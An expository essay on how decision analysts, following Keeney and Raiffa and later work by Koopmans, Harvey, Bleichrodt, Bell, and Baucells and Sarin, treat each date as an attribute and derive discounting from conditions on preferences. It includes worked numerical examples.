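# Preferences over time streams: Keeney and Raiffa's multiattribute treatment of discounting

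## Treating each date as a separate attribute

Discounting is the practice of giving an outcome less weight the later it occurs. An economist comparing two projects usually chooses an interest rate, reduces each year's net benefit by that rate compounded over the wait, and adds up the results to get each project's net present value. Decision analysts developed multiattribute utility theory for choices whose outcomes differ in several respects, or attributes, such as the cost, safety and noise of an airport site. If each year's result counts as a separate attribute, ten years of results make up a single outcome with ten attributes. The analyst then doesn't assume a discount rate at the start, because whether one exists depends on the decision maker's preferences.

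Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa treated time this way in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), as part of a larger effort to help a confused decision maker work out tradeoffs between aims that have no common measure. They began the work when Keeney was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Raiffa at Harvard, and finished it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where they circulated the manuscript as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney 1975).

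Cambridge University Press, which reissued Keeney and Raiffa's book in 1993, lists its ninth chapter, *Preferences Over Time*, under their names. Later writers credit the chapter to Richard F. Meyer, who had been publishing on multiperiod utility functions since 1970. They include Harvey (1986), in *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, and Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*.

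An attribute is a scale that measures how far a decision serves one objective. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the example of profit in 1975, in thousands of dollars. The date is part of the attribute, so profit in 1976 is a second attribute and profit in 1977 a third. The consequence of a decision over n periods is then a time stream (x1, x2, ..., xn), where xi is the outcome in period i. Keeney and Raiffa's typical case is the cash flow from a long-term investment, divided into months or quarters. They also allow for a continuous stream x(t), such as a rate of consumption, but concentrate on separate periods because analysts can recast many continuous problems that way without oversimplifying them, and because the methods for both are similar.

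Harvey assumes that one readily understood variable, xi, describes each period, and that the analyst may have calculated it by pricing nonmonetary effects or by adding up costs and benefits across people. A model built on such totals cannot reflect that the monetary value of a health gain depends on how rich people are that year, or that a year's benefits all went to a few people.

A value function V assigns a number to each time stream, with higher numbers for preferred streams and equal numbers for streams liked equally. Only the ranking matters, so if V is positive, its square or logarithm would serve just as well. The expected value of a utility function must also rank lotteries over streams, so a utility function reflects attitude to risk as well as order of preference. Every utility function is also a value function, but most value functions don't meet this extra requirement. A value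 function is enough when the streams are known in advance.

Specifying V stream by stream soon becomes impractical. *Separability*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of ten yes-or-no attributes, which have 1,024 combinations. With five possible income levels in each of ten years, there are 5^10 streams, nearly ten million. If V is a sum of yearly scores, it needs only five numbers for each year, or fifty in all. Judging between streams also gets harder as years are added, because anyone comparing two ten-year streams that differ in every year must keep twenty amounts in mind.

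Analysts therefore look for conditions on preferences that, where they hold, imply a simple form for the function. As Keeney describes the procedure, the analyst postulates a condition, derives the form, and then checks the condition with the person whose preferences are being assessed. For utility functions he favored conditions that never make anyone weigh more than two attributes at a time. He had tried this in his doctoral research with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The two attributes were the percentage of requests the hospital could not fill and the percentage of blood that passed its legal age limit unused. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, and Keeney thought the assessment went very smoothly, though it involved far fewer attributes than ten years of income would.

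### Asking whether the years are independent

The central condition is preferential independence, which much of the literature calls separability. Years 1 and 2 are preferentially independent of year 3 if a person's preferences between patterns for the first two years do not depend on the amount in year 3, as long as that amount is the same for both patterns.

An analyst can test this condition by asking a person to choose between two income patterns for years 1 and 2 while income in year 3 is held fixed. For example, if year 3 will bring $60,000, would the person prefer $60,000 in each of the first two years, or $40,000 and then $85,000? The analyst then asks the same question with $100,000 in year 3. The condition holds for years 1 and 2 if changing the income in year 3 never changes the person's choice between any two patterns for those years.

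The condition can fail for a reasonable person, such as someone who grows used to her income and dislikes a drop. Suppose she ranks streams by total income minus half of every fall from one year to the next. With 60 in year 3, the steady pattern scores 180. The other pattern totals 185 but includes a fall of 25, so it scores 172.5 and she picks the steady one. With 100 in year 3, neither stream contains a fall, so the scores are 220 and 225 and she switches. She still prefers more income in any given year, whatever the other years hold. Her preferences therefore satisfy the condition for each year separately but not for years 1 and 2 as a pair, which is why the condition has to cover groups of periods. Satiation can have the same effect, since a year 3 full of travel may make a trip in year 2 less appealing without changing the value of one in year 1.

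In *Discounted Utility and Present Value*, Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues (2015) link such failures to habit, satiation, addiction and the order in which outcomes arrive. They report that actual choices usually violate the condition, which they call arguably the most questionable assumption in most models of choice over time.

*Separability* defends independence by suggesting that a failure may be a sign that the list leaves out something the person cares about for its own sake. On that reading, the woman who hates a drop in income really cares about how satisfied she is each year, and her preferences may well be independent across years once the entries measure satisfaction. The chapter finds independence plausible for someone who cares only about pleasure and whose list records each day's pleasure. This defense is less useful to an analyst than to a philosopher, because a company or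 ministry can forecast income for year 3 but can hardly forecast satisfaction. Satisfaction in year 3 would also depend on income in year 2, so the entries could no longer vary freely. The condition is best judged case by case, for the outcomes the analyst proposes to list.

### The additive form

Where independence does hold, it yields a great deal. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if a person can rank all the streams consistently, if small changes in outcomes never make the ranking jump, and if at least three periods matter to her, then a value function of the form

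V(x1, ..., xn) = a1 v1(x1) + a2 v2(x2) + ... + an vn(xn)

exists exactly when every group of periods is preferentially independent of the rest. Each vi is a scale for outcomes in period i and each ai is a positive weight. At this stage the weights are a matter of bookkeeping, since one can always fold ai into vi. The sum is less arbitrary than an ordinary value function, however. The square of V would rank the streams in the same order, but it would not in general be a sum of yearly scores, and any two additive functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero and their unit.

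The analyst does not need to check every group of periods, because William Gorman proved in a theorem published in 1968 that independence of overlapping groups implies independence of larger ones. Harvey therefore requires only that each pair of neighboring periods be independent of the others, and Bleichrodt and colleagues require it only of pairs made up of the present and one later period. For ten years, either condition covers nine of the forty-five possible pairs. Bleichrodt and colleagues also restate the condition in a form that they expect people to find easier. They ask what extra payment today would exactly make up for the loss of an extra payment on some future day. This amount is the future payment's present value, and independence requires that it not depend on the payments on all the remaining days.

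With only two periods the test has nothing to work on, because there is no third period to vary. All that remains is the requirement that each year pass the test by itself, and this is too weak. The woman in the example shows why. Over two years she is indifferent between (80, 40) and (40, 60), which both score 100 by her rule, and between (40, 80) and (120, 40), which both score 120. If her value function were a sum, these two facts would give

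v1(80) + v2(40) = v1(40) + v2(60)

v1(40) + v2(80) = v1(120) + v2(40).

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives v1(80) + v2(80) = v1(120) + v2(60). She should therefore be indifferent between (80, 80) and (120, 60), but her rule scores them 160 and 150. Ruling out such cases takes an extra condition, double cancellation, which directly requires preferences to respect this kind of adding and cancelling. When three or more periods matter, independence between groups of periods already guarantees double cancellation.

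### From added scores to net present value

An additive value function is still much more general than net present value. The scales v1, v2 and so on may have different shapes, and a family that expects college fees in year 3 might value a given rise in income differently in that year than in year 1. To get one scale v for all periods, Harvey adds a condition on comparisons of tradeoffs. If a person would give up more to move from 20 to 30 than from 70 to 90 when the change comes in one period, the same must be true when it comes in any other period.

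Harvey and Østerdal (2005), in *Preferences Between Continuous Streams of Events*, use midpoints to the same end. Suppose someone would make exactly the same sacrifice in year 2 to raise year 1's income from 0 to 25 as to raise it from 25 to 100. Then 25 is her midvalue between 0 and 100 in year 1, and the condition requires it to be her midvalue in every other year too. The value function becomes

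V = a1 v(x1) + a2 v(x2) + ... + an v(xn),

and the weights now mean something, because they compare the same step on the same scale at different dates. This middle form has proved awkward to characterize in other ways. Bleichrodt and colleagues, who found short present-value conditions for several neighboring models, looked for one here without success.

The shape of v is separate from the weights. If v flattens as outcomes rise, an extra 10 is worth more in a year when the outcome is low than in one when it is high, and the person will accept a smaller total for a more even spread across years. Harvey and Østerdal call v an equity function for this reason, though they do not require it to flatten.

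Net present value is the case in which v is linear, so that V = a1 x1 + a2 x2 + ... + an xn. By Harvey's result, this requires that tradeoffs between two periods not depend on the base amounts, the sums already there before the change. If the weights are 1 for year 1 and 0.7 for year 3, then under a linear v an extra 10 in year 3 is worth an extra 7 in year 1, whatever the base amounts. Under a square-root v, with a base amount of 100 in year 1, it is worth about 7 if year 3 also starts at 100 and about 49 if year 3 starts at zero.

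Bleichrodt and colleagues regard the linear case as the usual model for financial markets and a fair approximation for individuals when the stakes are moderate. Outside these cases, they see no reason why a rational person should obey it, and they note that people often violate it. According to Harvey, most cost-benefit studies nevertheless assume it. Meyer's chapter assumes it too, and Bleichrodt and colleagues list linear utility among the chapter's restrictions that their later theorem removes.

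A small example shows how much can turn on this last step. Let the weights for three years be 1, 0.8 and 0.7, and compare the streams (100, 0, 100) and (64, 64, 36). If v is the square root, the scores are

10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.0

8 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 18.6,

and the second stream wins. If v is linear, they are

100 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 170

64 + 0.8 × 64 + 0.7 × 36 = 140.4,

and the first wins comfortably. The weights are the same in both calculations, so the reversal has nothing to do with how much the later years count. It comes entirely from the empty year in the middle, which the square root treats as a serious loss and the straight line as an ordinary shortfall of income.

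An analyst who assumed that v is linear could therefore misread a person's attitude to time. Someone who chooses (64, 64, 36) may have the weights above and a square-root v. To explain her choice with a linear v and the same weight of 0.7 on year 3, the analyst would need a weight greater than 1.26 on year 2, and would conclude that she cares more about income next year than about income now.

Such a weight would be odd, but the conditions so far allow it, because they require only that the weights be positive. In the example the weights fall by a fifth and then by an eighth, but 1, 1.3 and 0.2 would also have been allowed. Harvey and Østerdal call their weights a discounting function but let them rise with time. For the ratio between one year's weight and the next to be constant, we need a further condition that compares a tradeoff between two years with the same tradeoff between two other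 years.

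## How stationarity produces a constant discount factor

For finite streams, Keeney and Raiffa use a condition that Harvey reports as pairwise invariance, under which tradeoffs between two periods depend only on the number of periods between them. Suppose every year starts at 100, and a person would give up at most 8 in year 1 for an extra 10 in year 2. The condition implies that she would also give up at most 8 in year 2 for an extra 10 in year 3, and so on to the end of the stream.

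When one scale v serves every year, the dates affect such a tradeoff only through the ratio of the two weights. Pairwise invariance therefore makes a2/a1, a3/a2 and all the later ratios equal. If a is their common value and the first weight is 1, the weights are

1, a, a², ..., a^(n−1),

and the constant a is the discount factor. Once the first two weights are 1 and 0.8, the third has to be 0.64 and the fourth 0.512, so the earlier example with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.7 breaks the condition. Longer gaps need no separate check, since the ratio across two years is a² wherever the two years fall. In terms of interest, a equals 1/(1 + r), so a factor of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25 percent.

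An analyst can test the condition with few questions. Bleichrodt and Gafni (1996), in *Time preference, the discounted utility model and health*, consider a patient's health in each remaining year of life. Once the same scale applies in every year, they need only one pair of outcomes, such as a small improvement and a larger one. The factor is constant if, for every pair of consecutive years, the patient is indifferent between the small improvement in the first year and the larger one in the second. Ten years require nine comparisons. For money with a linear v, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2015) offered a shorter version. Value depends on stopwatch time rather than calendar time, so the amount today that offsets a payment t days from now must equal the amount tomorrow that offsets the same payment t + 1 days from now.

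None of this requires v to be linear, although v is linear in Keeney and Raiffa's chapter. According to the 2008 paper by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the chapter's Theorem 9.1 also assumes more independence between periods than a constant discount factor requires.

### Impatience as a further judgment

Factors of 1 and 1.25 also satisfy pairwise invariance, and the second gives the weights 1, 1.25 and 1.5625. Over a finite horizon, the condition makes the ratio between successive weights constant but does not determine whether the weights fall. Bleichrodt and Gafni therefore list impatience as a separate condition in their theorem. It requires that having the better of two health states first be at least as good as having it second. They conclude that the factor is no greater than 1 only after adding this condition.

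It is a substantive addition, because people have reasons to want some good things later and some bad things sooner. Bleichrodt and Gafni cite anticipation and dread, and don't consider it irrational for a patient to want an unpleasant event over with. They also cite studies in which people preferred to receive the same wages in rising rather than falling order. A factor above 1 would reproduce that ranking, but possibly for the wrong reason. If people like rising wages because they dislike a drop in income, independence between years fails, and no choice of weights can represent their preferences.

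### Koopmans's infinite streams

With an infinite horizon, impatience need not be a separate assumption. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) asked whether a preference for earlier satisfaction follows from simpler conditions. He placed five postulates on the function that ranks infinite consumption streams, which he called programs.

*The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a teaching page on the history of economics from the HET Website, lists five postulates. Continuity means that small changes to a stream never make its value jump. Sensitivity means that changing only the first outcome of a stream can change its value. The third postulate makes preferences over first outcomes independent of what follows, and vice versa. The fourth is stationarity, and the fifth requires that a best and a worst stream exist.

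Stationarity means that if two streams have the same first outcome, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change the preference between them. In symbols, (α, x1, x2, ...) is at least as good as (α, y1, y2, ...) exactly when (x1, x2, ...) is at least as good as (y1, y2, ...). If someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, and nothing else differs, she must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

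Koopmans concluded that the postulates imply impatience, "at least for certain broad classes of programs". That is a weaker result than a constant discount factor. The postulates give a recursive function, in which the value of a stream depends on the first outcome and on the value of the stream that follows:

U(x1, x2, x3, ...) = W(x1, U(x2, x3, ...)).

Consider an example in which outcomes run from 0 to 30 and

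U(x1, x2, ...) = x1 + (0.5 + x1/100) × U(x2, x3, ...).

The factor on the future is 0.5 after an outcome of 0 and 0.8 after an outcome of 30. A person with this function satisfies all five postulates. Her preferences are stationary and she is impatient, always wanting the larger of two neighboring outcomes first, but she has no constant discount factor. Her choice between 10 in each of the first two periods and 0 followed by 30 depends on the later outcomes. If every later outcome is 0, she prefers the steady pair, which scores 16 against 15. If every later outcome is 30, the outcomes from period 3 on are worth 150, and she prefers 0 followed by 30, which scores 75 against 70.

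Economists have sometimes wanted the discount factor to vary. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, point out that a consumer with a constant discount factor who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit, unless the rate exactly matches her impatience. If households have different constant factors, the most patient one ends up owning all the capital. A recursive utility function avoids these results by letting impatience vary with consumption.

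To get the discounted sum, Koopmans also assumed that tradeoffs between the first two periods do not depend on later consumption, which is the condition the person in the example violates. The sum was a by-product of the 1960 article, and he returned to it in a 1972 chapter. In between, Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson (1964) developed the idea of time perspective, which is that the difference in value between two streams shrinks when the same outcome is put in front of both and everything else happens a period later.

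The HET Website's explanation for this, that the postponed streams have a period in common and so are less different, is incomplete. Over a finite horizon with a discount factor of 1, a shared first year doesn't change the difference. The infinite horizon must also matter, as Koopmans indicated in a paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He reported that no utility function over all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy the other postulates.

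### From one pair of periods to the discounted sum

The later proof by Bleichrodt and colleagues shows where the argument uses the infinite horizon. They start with streams that eventually reach some outcome α and stay there forever. They assume a complete and consistent ranking, continuity on these streams, sensitivity to the first period, stationarity, and independence of tradeoffs between periods 1 and 2. They also need a condition on the distant future, but only at the end of the proof.

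The first step spreads independence from one pair of periods to all of them. Preferences over periods 1 and 2 do not depend on what comes later. Put a common outcome in front, and by stationarity the same is true of periods 2 and 3, then of periods 3 and 4, and so on. Stationarity also makes preferences over everything from period 2 onward independent of period 1, and repetition extends this to every later starting point. These groups overlap, so by Gorman's theorem every group of periods is independent of the rest, and the value function is a sum:

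f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fT(xT) + a term for α forever after.

An analyst with ten finite periods had to assume independence for nine pairs, whereas here one pair is enough.

To find the weights, we again place the same outcome in front of every stream. This moves x1 to period 2, x2 to period 3, and so on, so each stream now scores f2(x1) + f3(x2) + ... plus a constant. The ranking of the streams has not changed, so this sum can differ from the original only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. If every f assigns zero to the same reference outcome, then f2 = a f1, f3 = a f2, and so on, with the same a throughout. Writing v for f1, the function for period t is a^(t−1) v.

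So far a could be any positive number. Now let R(α) be the value of receiving α forever, starting today. That is the same as receiving α today and then α forever from tomorrow, so

R(α) = v(α) + a R(α).

If a is 1, the two R terms cancel and v(α) is zero for every α. The person then doesn't care what happens in period 1, which contradicts sensitivity. For any other a, R(α) = v(α)/(1 − a). With a = 0.8, getting an outcome worth 1 in every period forever has a total value of 5, the same as the usual discounted sum.

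A discount factor a above 1 makes the denominator, 1 − a, negative. Suppose a = 2, a day of bread is worth 0 and a day of cake is worth 1. Cake for T days followed by bread forever scores 2^T − 1, so one day of cake scores 1, two days score 3 and three days score 7. Bread forever scores 0, but cake forever scores 1/(1 − 2), or −1. This person prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days, and more strongly the longer the cake lasts, yet prefers bread forever to cake forever.

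These strange preferences still satisfy stationarity, independence and the other conditions used so far. Monotonicity would exclude them by requiring that a stream that is better in every period be better overall. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead use a condition they call tail robustness, under which the sufficiently remote future has little effect on preference. If a stream is worse than bread forever, then following it for long enough and switching to bread must also be worse than bread forever. The same must hold if "worse" is replaced by "better", or bread by any other constant outcome.

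Impatience therefore comes from stationarity together with requirements on infinite streams. A planner with a ten-year horizon never has to compare cake forever with bread forever, so that planner's discount factor can still be above 1. The requirements can be easy to miss because continuity looks like a technical convenience. Becker and Boyd credit Koopmans with first noticing that it contains an assumption about myopia when streams are infinite.

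### A hidden limit on the scale

Koopmans's postulate of a best and a worst stream limits how good or bad any outcome can be. He considered dropping it, but Bleichrodt and colleagues found that his remaining conditions still keep v bounded if preferences cover every possible stream.

Suppose outcomes are amounts of money with no upper limit, a is 0.5, and v is linear. A stream that pays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on then adds 1 to the discounted sum in every period, so its sum is infinite. Streams with infinite sums must rank above all those with finite sums. There is no best stream with a finite sum, because increasing the first payment of any such stream improves it. There is also no worst stream with an infinite sum, because slightly reducing one payment makes the stream worse but leaves its sum infinite.

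Koopmans also assumed that the values of all streams fill an unbroken interval. If some streams had finite sums and others had infinite sums, the interval would split into a lower part with no highest point and an upper part with no lowest point. That is impossible, because the value at the split would have to belong to one part or the other. Streams with infinite sums therefore cannot exist, and v has to level off below some ceiling. This rules out both the linear scale behind net present value and the square root.

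Bleichrodt and colleagues remove the limit by not requiring preferences to cover every stream. Their theorem applies to any collection that contains all eventually constant streams, provided that each stream in the collection is tail robust and exactly as good as some constant stream. These two requirements use preferences alone to pick out the streams with finite discounted sums, without first assuming the scale or the discount factor.

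In a growing economy, whether the sum is finite depends on v as well as a. If consumption grows by 6 percent a year and a is 0.95, a linear v makes each year's term about 0.7 percent larger than the last (0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007), so the sum is infinite. A square-root v makes each term about 2 percent smaller, so the sum is finite. Over a fixed number of years, the sum is always finite.

### Choosing today and choosing again later

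Stationarity concerns choices made on a single day. It is easy to confuse with a promise not to change one's mind, and the terminology adds to the confusion. In 2015, for example, Bleichrodt and colleagues discussed comparisons between today's and tomorrow's value under the heading "time consistency."

Yoram Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three properties. Stationarity means that, at a single decision date, the ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same when both are delayed equally. Time invariance means that preferences depend on how far away outcomes are when the person chooses, whatever the calendar date. Time consistency means that the ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same as the decision date moves closer to them. Any two of these properties imply the third.

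Take a person whose v is linear and whose weights are 1 for an immediate payment, 0.7 for one a year away and 0.63 for one two years away. She prefers 100 now to 120 in a year, because the weighted values are 100 and 84. She also prefers 120 in two years to 100 in one year, because the weighted values are 75.6 and 70. These choices violate stationarity, even though she makes both today. Suppose she plans to wait for the 120. If next year she applies the same weights to the same delays, she will take the 100 instead, so she is time invariant but inconsistent. If she keeps the weights she originally gave those two calendar years, she will wait, so she is consistent but not time invariant.

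Harvey makes the comparison for a whole society. Under a constant discount factor, society makes the same tradeoff between 2050 and 2051 today as it will in 2050. Under his alternative weights, which fall more slowly for more distant dates, society gives the two years more nearly equal weight today than it will in 2050.

Public bodies face a further difficulty because their decision makers change. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what could justify a fixed schedule of discount rates when successive decision makers have different tastes. To answer this, Webb separates the discounting of utility from changes in the utility itself, relying on a condition called time tradeoff invariance.

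### Evidence of decreasing impatience

Many experiments have found that people violate constant discounting, typically by demanding proportionally more to wait from today until tomorrow than to wait an extra day later on. Bleichrodt and colleagues noted in 2015 that the main violations appear when the comparison no longer includes the present. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a model that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson popularized in 1997, applies one extra reduction to everything that isn't immediate and then discounts at a constant factor. The weights 1, 0.7 and 0.63 fit this pattern, since every ratio between successive weights after the first would be 0.9.

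Such choices don't by themselves show that a person will abandon her plans. In Halevy's experiments at least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences.

Defenders of constant discounting can reply that these findings describe how people choose, while decision analysis is meant to help them choose well. If the woman who prefers the 120 foresees that she will take the 100 instead, she may decide that her present weights serve her badly. Bleichrodt and Gafni see the same danger in health studies, where replacing a constant rate with a variable one may lead people to behave inconsistently.

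They nevertheless reject the constant rate as a norm. They ask why a patient who is indifferent between one improvement now and another after some delay must still be indifferent when both are put off by a year. They also observe that if a government's discount rate is supposed to reflect citizens' preferences, it is unclear why the aggregate should obey a model that the individuals violate. Bleichrodt later judged stationarity more favorably. In 2008 he and his coauthors wrote that they knew of no other preference condition so appealing, simple and powerful, though they also called it the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model.

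The argument from consistency supports stationarity only for someone whose preferences are also time invariant. A ministry could avoid reversals without a constant discount factor by assigning a weight to each calendar year and keeping to it. But its officials in 2050 would then have to give 2051 the weight their predecessors chose decades earlier, even if they would choose a different one if they were starting over.

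## When the outcomes in a stream are uncertain

Investors and ministries rarely know what outcomes each stream will produce. They therefore need a utility function, and a stronger independence assumption to keep that function simple.

### Independence for lotteries

A group of years is utility independent of the other years if a person's preferences among lotteries over that group do not depend on the outcomes in the other years, as long as those outcomes are certain and the same for every lottery. For example, when year 2 will bring $50,000, a person might find a sure $62,000 in year 1 exactly as good as even odds of $40,000 and $100,000. The $62,000 is the lottery's certainty equivalent, and if year 1 is utility independent of year 2, it must be the same when year 2 will bring $150,000. Because a sure outcome is a lottery with one possible result, utility independence implies preferential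 independence.

Bell (1975) explains in *Conditional Utility Independence and Its Application to Time Streams* that Meyer applied the condition by cutting the stream in two after each year in turn and assuming that the earlier and later blocks were utility independent of each other at every cut (nine cuts for a ten-year stream). The utility function must then be either a sum or a product of functions for the separate years.

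A single cut shows why. Give some base stream a utility of zero. Let u1 be the utility of the earlier block when the later one is at its base level, and u2 the reverse. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit, so a change in the later block can only shift or stretch the scale for the earlier block. This gives U = u2 + g u1, where g depends only on the later block. By the same reasoning U = u1 + h u2, where h depends only on the earlier block. Setting the two equal makes (g − 1)/u2 equal to (h − 1)/u1. The first ratio depends only on the later block and the second only on the earlier one, so both must equal some constant k, and

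U = u1 + u2 + k u1 u2.

The same k has to serve at every cut. If it is zero, utility is the sum of the yearly terms. Otherwise, the general form is

1 + kU = (1 + k u1)(1 + k u2) ... (1 + k un).

Two lotteries over two years show how an interaction term changes the result from additive utility. Lottery A gives even odds of two good years or two bad years. Lottery B gives even odds of a good year then a bad one, or a bad year then a good one. Both offer the same chance of a good outcome in each year. With additive utility and weights of 0.5 and 0.5, two good years score 1, one good year scores 0.5 and two bad years score 0, so both lotteries score 0.5. If the weights are instead 0.7 and 0.7, with an interaction term of −0.4 that applies only when both years are good, two good years still score 1, but one good year scores 0.7. Lottery A then scores 0.5 and lottery B scores 0.7.

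The second person dislikes the risk of two bad years together, which Harvey describes as an aversion to catastrophe. A positive interaction term represents the preferences of someone who needs two good years in a row, perhaps to finish a degree. With both weights at 0.3 and an interaction term of 0.4, lottery B scores only 0.3.

All three people rank the sure streams identically, so an analyst who asked only about sure streams could not tell them apart. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a person with multiplicative utility still has an additive value function. Harvey therefore builds utility in two steps, first fitting an additive value function V to choices among sure streams and then applying a function f to V to represent attitude to risk across periods. If f is a straight line, utility is additive.

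### Three ways to discount a risky project

Baucells and Sarin (2007) report in *Evaluating Time Streams of Income* that Keeney and Raiffa list three methods people suggest for risky streams. The first is to calculate the expected utility of each year's income, discount these utilities and add them up. The second is to discount each year's certainty equivalent. The third is to calculate the net present value of every possible stream and then take the expected utility of those present values.

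Baucells and Sarin compare three valuation methods on a project that David Bell described in 1974. In one year it will bring either a profit of $1 million or a loss of $90,000, at even odds. The discount rate is 10 percent and the firm's utility function is u(x) = ln(x + 100,000). The expected present value, which ignores risk, is $413,636. Baucells and Sarin report that the project's certainty equivalent today is −$63,334 if the firm discounts expected utility, $4,437 if it discounts the certainty equivalent, and $35,451 if it takes the utility of present values.

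The first figure depends on where the utility scale has its zero. The project's expected utility next year is 11.5606, which discounts to 10.5096, the utility of a payment of −$63,334. By the same calculation, a project certain to pay nothing next year would be worth −$64,888 today. Measuring money in thousands of dollars would change the value of Bell's project to −$31,294, although the firm's attitude to risk would be the same.

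The calculation leaves out the utility of receiving nothing in the other year. If the firm takes the project, it gets nothing now and the lottery later. If it takes a sure payment instead, it gets the payment now and nothing later. The utility of receiving nothing is 11.5129, or 10.4663 after discounting, so the two are equally good when

11.5129 + 10.5096 = u(payment) + 10.4663.

The payment is then about $4,430, wherever the zero lies. Discounting expected utilities and discounting certainty equivalents therefore almost agree on this project.

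These figures differ from $35,451 for another reason. The utility function fits a firm with $100,000 in reserve. A loss of $90,000 would leave it only $10,000, which has a very low utility on a logarithmic scale. Under the third method, the analyst first discounts the loss to $81,818, which leaves $18,182. This in effect assumes that the reserve earns 10 percent and grows to $110,000 before the project pays off. If the reserve is $110,000 next year, discounting the certainty equivalent also gives $35,451. To choose between the two figures, the analyst has to know whether the reserve earns interest.

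Baucells and Sarin argue for the third method on more general grounds. They start from the principle that it is always better to receive income now than later. Suppose someone with a square-root utility function and a discount factor of 0.9 can choose between $50,000 now and $25,000 now plus $25,000 in a year. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the single payment scores 7.07 and the two payments score 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Discounting utilities would therefore lead her to postpone half the money without interest, contrary to the principle.

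Discounting certainty equivalents can also violate the principle. Suppose the same person can have $50,000 in each of two years, or toss a coin between that stream and one that pays $100,000 in the first year and nothing in the second. By the principle, the coin toss can only help her. But its certainty equivalents are about $72,900 in the first year and $12,500 in the second, worth about $84,100 after discounting, while the sure stream is worth $95,000. The calculation treats the years as separate risks, so it leaves out that she gets nothing in the second year only if she got $100,000 in the first. Baucells and Sarin make an exception for companies with well-diversified investors, provided that the certainty equivalents come from the market price of risk and not from one person's utility function.

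The third method avoids both problems because only the present value of income matters. This makes sense for someone who can borrow and lend at about the same rate. She can take the $50,000 now, lend half of it and have more than $25,000 next year. If her utility from each year's consumption is a logarithmic or power function, her best plan is to consume a fixed share of the present value each year, and the same function is then also her utility for money.

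The principle does not extend to consumption. *A Paradox in Time Preference* (Baucells and Sarin, 1999) points out that most people would rather have one pizza now and another later than two now, and discounted utility can represent that preference. The principle also fails for a household that cannot borrow, since a year without income may also be a year without much consumption.

The third method also conflicts with Meyer's conditions unless utility is linear or exponential. With logarithmic utility, Bell's project is worth $35,451 to a firm that expects no other income. If the firm is also certain to receive $1 million today, the project is worth about $330,000, because the possible loss is small relative to the firm's reserves. The firm's choice between the project and a sure $100,000 therefore depends on income in another year, which violates utility independence.

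### When attitudes to risk depend on neighboring years

Utility independence can also fail because people compare one year with the next. Bell's example is a politician who would rather never raise pensions than raise them in one period and lower them in the next.

Bell met a similar case at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, in a study of a forest pest. The decision maker had to judge streams of profit from lumber, employment in the industry and the forest's recreational potential. Bell (1975), in *A Utility Function for Time Streams Having Inter Period Dependencies*, found that Meyer's conditions seemed appropriate for recreation but not for employment, where the decision maker was risk averse about levels above the previous year's and risk seeking about levels below it.

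Suppose last year's employment was 1,000 jobs. He would prefer a sure 1,100 to even odds of 1,000 or 1,200, but he would prefer even odds of 800 or 1,000 to a sure 900. If last year's employment had been 800, he would prefer the sure 900. Since his choice between the same two options depends on the year before, no sum or product of yearly functions can represent his preferences.

Bell replaced utility independence with a weaker condition. Once we fix the outcome in year i, the years before it and the years after it must be utility independent of each other. Year i can affect attitudes to risk on both sides, but years 1 and 3 can affect each other only through year 2. For four or more periods this again gives a sum or a product, now made of functions for pairs of neighboring years. The additive version is

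U = u(x1, x2) + u(x2, x3) + ... + u(xn−1, xn) − u(x2) − ... − u(xn−1).

The subtractions prevent double counting, since every year except the first and last appears in two pairs. This form can represent the preferences of the woman in the first section, who violated independence by subtracting half of every fall in income.

The extra flexibility requires the analyst to assess nine two-year functions for a ten-year stream. Bell reduces this to a single two-year function and one or two discount constants by assuming that preferences among lotteries over neighboring years do not depend on which two years they are. This assumption extends stationarity to lotteries, and Bell considers it reasonable when there are no deadlines or other special dates.

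### Why the date of resolution matters

Two lotteries over streams can have the same probabilities but differ in when the person learns the result. Keeney and Raiffa name this timing and the choice of horizon as important features of preferences over time.

Learning an outcome early can help a person plan. In an example from Baucells and Sarin's 2007 paper, someone has $300 now and will either gain $100 or lose $50 in the second period, with equal probability. Her utility is the sum of the logarithms of consumption in the two periods, and there is no interest or discounting. If she learns the result at once, she can split the money evenly, consuming $200 in each period if she gains or $125 in each if she loses, and the prospect is worth $316 to her. If she has to choose her first-period consumption before she knows, she consumes $147 and is left with either $253 or $103, which lowers the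 prospect's worth to $308.

A serious limit of the third method, which takes the utility of present values, is that it must treat two projects with the same probabilities of each present value as equally good, however long the investor has to wait to learn the outcome. Baucells and Sarin therefore assume that all uncertainty resolves before consumption begins.

People may also care about the news even when they can't act on it. One patient may want a test result sooner just to end the worry, and another may prefer not to know yet. Harvey leaves this out of his models and refers to Meyer's discussion of "anxiety along the way."

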